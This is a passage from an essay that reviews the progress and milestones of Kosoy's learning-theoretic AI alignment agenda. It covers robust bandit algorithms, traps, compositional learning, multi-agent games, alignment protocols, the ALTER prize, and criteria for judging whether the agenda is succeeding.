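Robust bandits, which Kosoy used to call imprecise, are the easiest place to look for efficient algorithms because the agent's choices don't change its situation. In Kosoy and Pathak's version, the arms form a ball, and so do the possible outcomes. Each hypothesis constrains the average outcome with linear equations that depend on the arm.

The simpler algorithm keeps a region of combinations of arm and average outcome that it currently treats as possible. It picks the arm with the best worst case in that region and plays it for a block of rounds. If the block's average outcome falls outside the region, the algorithm enlarges the region and picks again. Each enlargement increases the region's volume by at least a fixed factor, so there can be only a few. With a million rounds, each block lasts 10,000 rounds. The improved algorithm measures after every round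 how far the outcomes have strayed from the region, so it can abandon a bad choice much sooner.

Picking the arm is the difficult step, because the algorithm has to find the arm with the best worst case. Kosoy and Pathak rewrite the search for each worst case as a maximization, so the whole step becomes a single maximization that a known method can solve in polynomial time.

Small changes to the problem make finding the best arm NP-hard, even for someone who knows which hypothesis is true. One such change is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes. Another is to let the arms form a shape with flat faces. An older algorithm is efficient when there are few arms, but its regret grows with the square root of their number.

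The result for the ball is a narrow success, because many practical problems have a finite list of outcomes. A fast algorithm for a problem somebody wants to solve, such as the traffic-light problem in Kosoy's thesis, would be much better evidence.

Appel and Kosoy's bound for multi-step tasks covers worlds small enough to list state by state. The next aim is a bound that depends on the world's structure. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes separating a background, which the agent can't affect, from a foreground, which it can. For a delivery robot, the weather is background and the robot's position is foreground. Ordinary bounds grow with the time the agent needs to get from any state to any other, which is a problem when some states include a snowstorm the robot can't bring about. A bound that depended only on travel time between foreground states could allow infinitely many kinds of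 weather.

A harder aim is to let the agent discover which features of its observations matter. Ortner and colleagues have a bound for this, but it grows with the number of ways to represent the world. Ten yes-or-no sensors give 1,024 possible observations, and there are 2^1024, or about 10^308, ways to sort these into two states. Kosoy therefore considers the bound extremely weak for real agents.

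There is still no efficient algorithm, even for small tabular problems. Kosoy and Pathak suggest their methods might help, but leave the question open. The infra-Bayesian agent that Aryal and colleagues built handles only problems without states.

### Traps and compositional languages

Learning with traps needs a standard that an agent can meet without a flawless advisor. Kosoy's expanding safety envelope, in which trying safe actions reveals further safe ones, suggests one. If the agent's beliefs ever come close to a prior under which it can discover safe actions step by step, its performance should meet a stated minimum from then on. Reaching this milestone would require specifying that minimum and proving that a feasible algorithm achieves it.

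CORAL also hopes to handle traps with metacognitive agents, which can run programs and use the results to plan. Learning theorists already know how to identify an unknown finite-state machine in a similar way. The learner can run the machine on any input, or guess how it works and, if the guess is wrong, receive an input that shows the error. Suppose the machine accepts strings in which the number of 1s is divisible by three, and the learner guesses divisible by two. The string 11 refutes the guess, because it has two 1s and the machine rejects it.

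When the learner can ask both kinds of question, the number it needs to identify the machine grows only polynomially with the machine's number of states. Kosoy asks whether an agent could use a method like this to plan well in a dangerous world. A proof that it could would be good evidence for the agenda, but only if the proof also covered programs that do harm when the agent runs them.

Kosoy asks whether finding the best plan in a world with traps is PSPACE-hard or only as hard as a typical NP-hard problem. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE-hard problems are harder. If this problem is PSPACE-hard, she thinks researchers are much less likely to reach this milestone of establishing how close a fast algorithm can get to the best plan.

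In 2023, Kosoy required a frugal universal prior to make both planning and learning feasible, and suspected that learning was the more demanding requirement. She and Pathak have now shown this for bandits, with an example in which anyone who knows the true hypothesis can easily find the best arm, but learning is computationally hard. This matters for the compositional language because a language with feasible planning, such as the one Kosoy already has, may still be no use to a learner.

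Someone could also claim success too easily by defining "rich enough for the real world" loosely. A fair test would fix a list of environments in advance, including some with interacting parts, and require the language to describe each briefly.

Kosoy calls *Ambiguous Online Learning* her first rigorous work on compositional learning. Her measure of a hypothesis class's difficulty behaves well when she splits the class into parts in certain ways. But she reported that her attempts to get efficient algorithms from it "haven't produced much so far" and that she was more optimistic about other approaches.

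One of these may be string machines, a way of building automata from diagrams. Ali Cataltepe, whom Kosoy mentored in the MATS training programme, has worked out how to account for their computing time. Other MATS scholars had drafted a paper on the language in which planning is feasible, and around the start of 2025 Kosoy hoped they would finish it that year. She still considered the whole problem very much open.

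### Agents that nobody designed to fit together

Infra-Bayesian agents already have a guarantee for zero-sum games, because each can plan for the worst the other could do. The milestone is a guarantee for games where the players could gain by cooperating, one that holds even if the agents' designers haven't coordinated.

Kosoy and Pathak describe the grain-of-truth problem as finding a "general and natural" class of strategies that contains its own learner, and they still consider it open. Whether a class solves the problem depends heavily on what counts as general and natural. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A class containing only the strategy of always defecting contains its own learner, because the best response to constant defection is to defect. This solution is useless, so a serious solution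 needs a class that includes a range of strategies chosen in advance.

Kosoy has also made a more precise conjecture about repeated games between players who usually choose the better strategy but sometimes choose one that is slightly worse. Suppose two players meet for 1,000 rounds. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Against someone who always defects, constant defection earns 1,000. Tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, earns 999. The difference is so small that these players would use both strategies about equally often. But against an equal mixture of the two, constant defection earns 1,002 on average and tit for tat earns about 2,000, so the players move towards cooperation.

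She conjectures that this happens in every repeated game if the players are patient enough, make errors at the right frequency, and can use strategies with enough memory. In the limit, no player could then do better without another doing worse. The conjecture is a good test because a single game in which such players settled on a worse outcome would refute it.

In 2024, Hanna Gabor, another MATS scholar, wrote about a newer approach called infra-Bayesian haggling. Kosoy later described it as the most promising direction for situations with several agents. Kosoy has also acknowledged that deriving ordinary game theory from learning may not be a reasonable aim, so failing to derive it wouldn't by itself count heavily against the agenda.

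### Trained networks and a complete protocol

A successful prediction about trained networks would answer the objection about deep learning most directly. In the discussion of *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy wrote that nobody yet knew how to formulate the guarantees she thinks deep learning satisfies. Experimenters can't test for these guarantees until somebody formulates them.

A good test would need a prediction on which rival theories disagree. Suppose one theory of compositional learning implied that a network needs twice as many examples when a task has twice as many parts, while a rival theory implied four times as many. Experimenters could train networks on tasks with 10, 20 and 40 parts. The largest task should need four times as many examples as the smallest under the first theory, and 16 times as many under the second. Theorists would have to derive the prediction from the agenda's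 own mathematics and publish it before the experiment. Cole Wyeth's prediction about language models wasn't derived from that mathematics.

Even a correct prediction about the number of examples would bear on safety only indirectly. AISI wants to identify what determines how trained systems generalize and use those factors for control. A prediction of when a network will keep or abandon its trained goal in new situations would be much more useful for that.

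The last milestone is a complete theorem for one alignment protocol, with assumptions that people can check before the AI is able to do serious harm. Kosoy's delegation theorem is complete, but it assumes that the advisor will never make a fatal mistake, and people can't establish that from a good record. Physicalist Superimitation doesn't yet have a theorem.

Her plan for that proposal starts with an informal model, which is where it stood in 2023. The next stage is a rigorous toy model with unrealistic assumptions. At first, its calculations may be possible only in principle, or even impossible. Later versions have to work within limited memory, and then also run in a feasible time. After that comes a model that people could conceivably build if all other work on AI capabilities stopped and they had a century to do it. She would then move on to a practical system.

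The theorem could be about a protocol other than this proposal. Kosoy expects the theory to apply to others, including debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. With a simpler protocol, researchers might find out sooner whether the theory can support a complete safety argument.

### The ALTER prize

In September 2022, ALTER offered $50,000 for the best substantial contribution to the agenda submitted before 1 October 2023. The eight topics included traps, infra-Bayesian logic, population games and infra-Bayesian physicalism. An entry had to contain either a new theorem that was difficult to prove or an unexpected new definition with many natural properties.

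Kosoy was to choose three finalists, and four judges would then each score them from 0 to 4. A finalist needed a total of at least 12 out of 16 to win the prize. ALTER excluded its own employees and anyone else it supported, and promised no mentorship. Kosoy organised the contest mainly to find people to hire who could work with little guidance.

The prize received one entry, which wasn't good enough to win. Lack of interest is at most part of the reason. By the end of 2023, ALTER had received well over 100 responses from people interested in mathematical alignment, though filling in a form takes far less effort than proving a theorem. The prize may also have been too small for the work. If an entry took six months and had a one in four chance of winning, its expected payment was $12,500.

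The prize is therefore poor evidence about whether the mathematics is sound, but better evidence that outsiders can't easily contribute without help. That matters because Kosoy wants many researchers to work on the agenda in parallel. If an outsider won a similar contest without her guidance, that would be a good sign that the problems are clear and that the field can grow.

### Signs against the agenda

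Kosoy wrote in 2023 that the programme had met no obstacle that cast doubt on the entire endeavour. The NP-hardness results for bandits don't change that by themselves, because they concern the worst cases for particular shapes. An impossibility result for traps or compositional languages would be more serious if it covered every class rich enough for the real world. The agenda needs an agent that can both avoid traps and learn in a world with an enormous number of states, so success with bandits couldn't make up for such a result.

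Several more years without outside contributors would also count against the agenda. Shallow Review, a survey of alignment research, lists six papers under the agenda and ten under natural abstractions, a programme that seeks a theory of concepts. Paper counts are a poor measure of quality, and there are some recent signs of wider interest. The paper on the working infra-Bayesian agent had 15 authors, none of whom listed CORAL as an affiliation. Pathak, who had earlier questioned the definition of infra-Bayesian regret, now works with CORAL, and Coefficient Giving has begun funding the group.

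Interest from mainstream learning theorists would be stronger evidence. Kosoy has suggested studying an easier version of ambiguous prediction, in which the learner gives one answer instead of a set. Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David have introduced a framework of this kind, in which the learner may give any answer that the true hypothesis allows. This suggests that incomplete hypotheses are interesting apart from their use in alignment. The evidence would be stronger still if such researchers also used the agenda's results to solve their own problems.

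The most worrying sign would be protocols that stay informal, because theorems about learning can't replace an argument that a particular AI is safe. Kosoy deliberately put the foundations first, so slow early progress on Physicalist Superimitation isn't surprising. Her 2023 status report ends with "See you all in 2028!", and by then the agenda will be ten years old. If none of its protocols has reached even the toy-model stage by that point, it will be hard to argue that the foundations are leading to a safe design.
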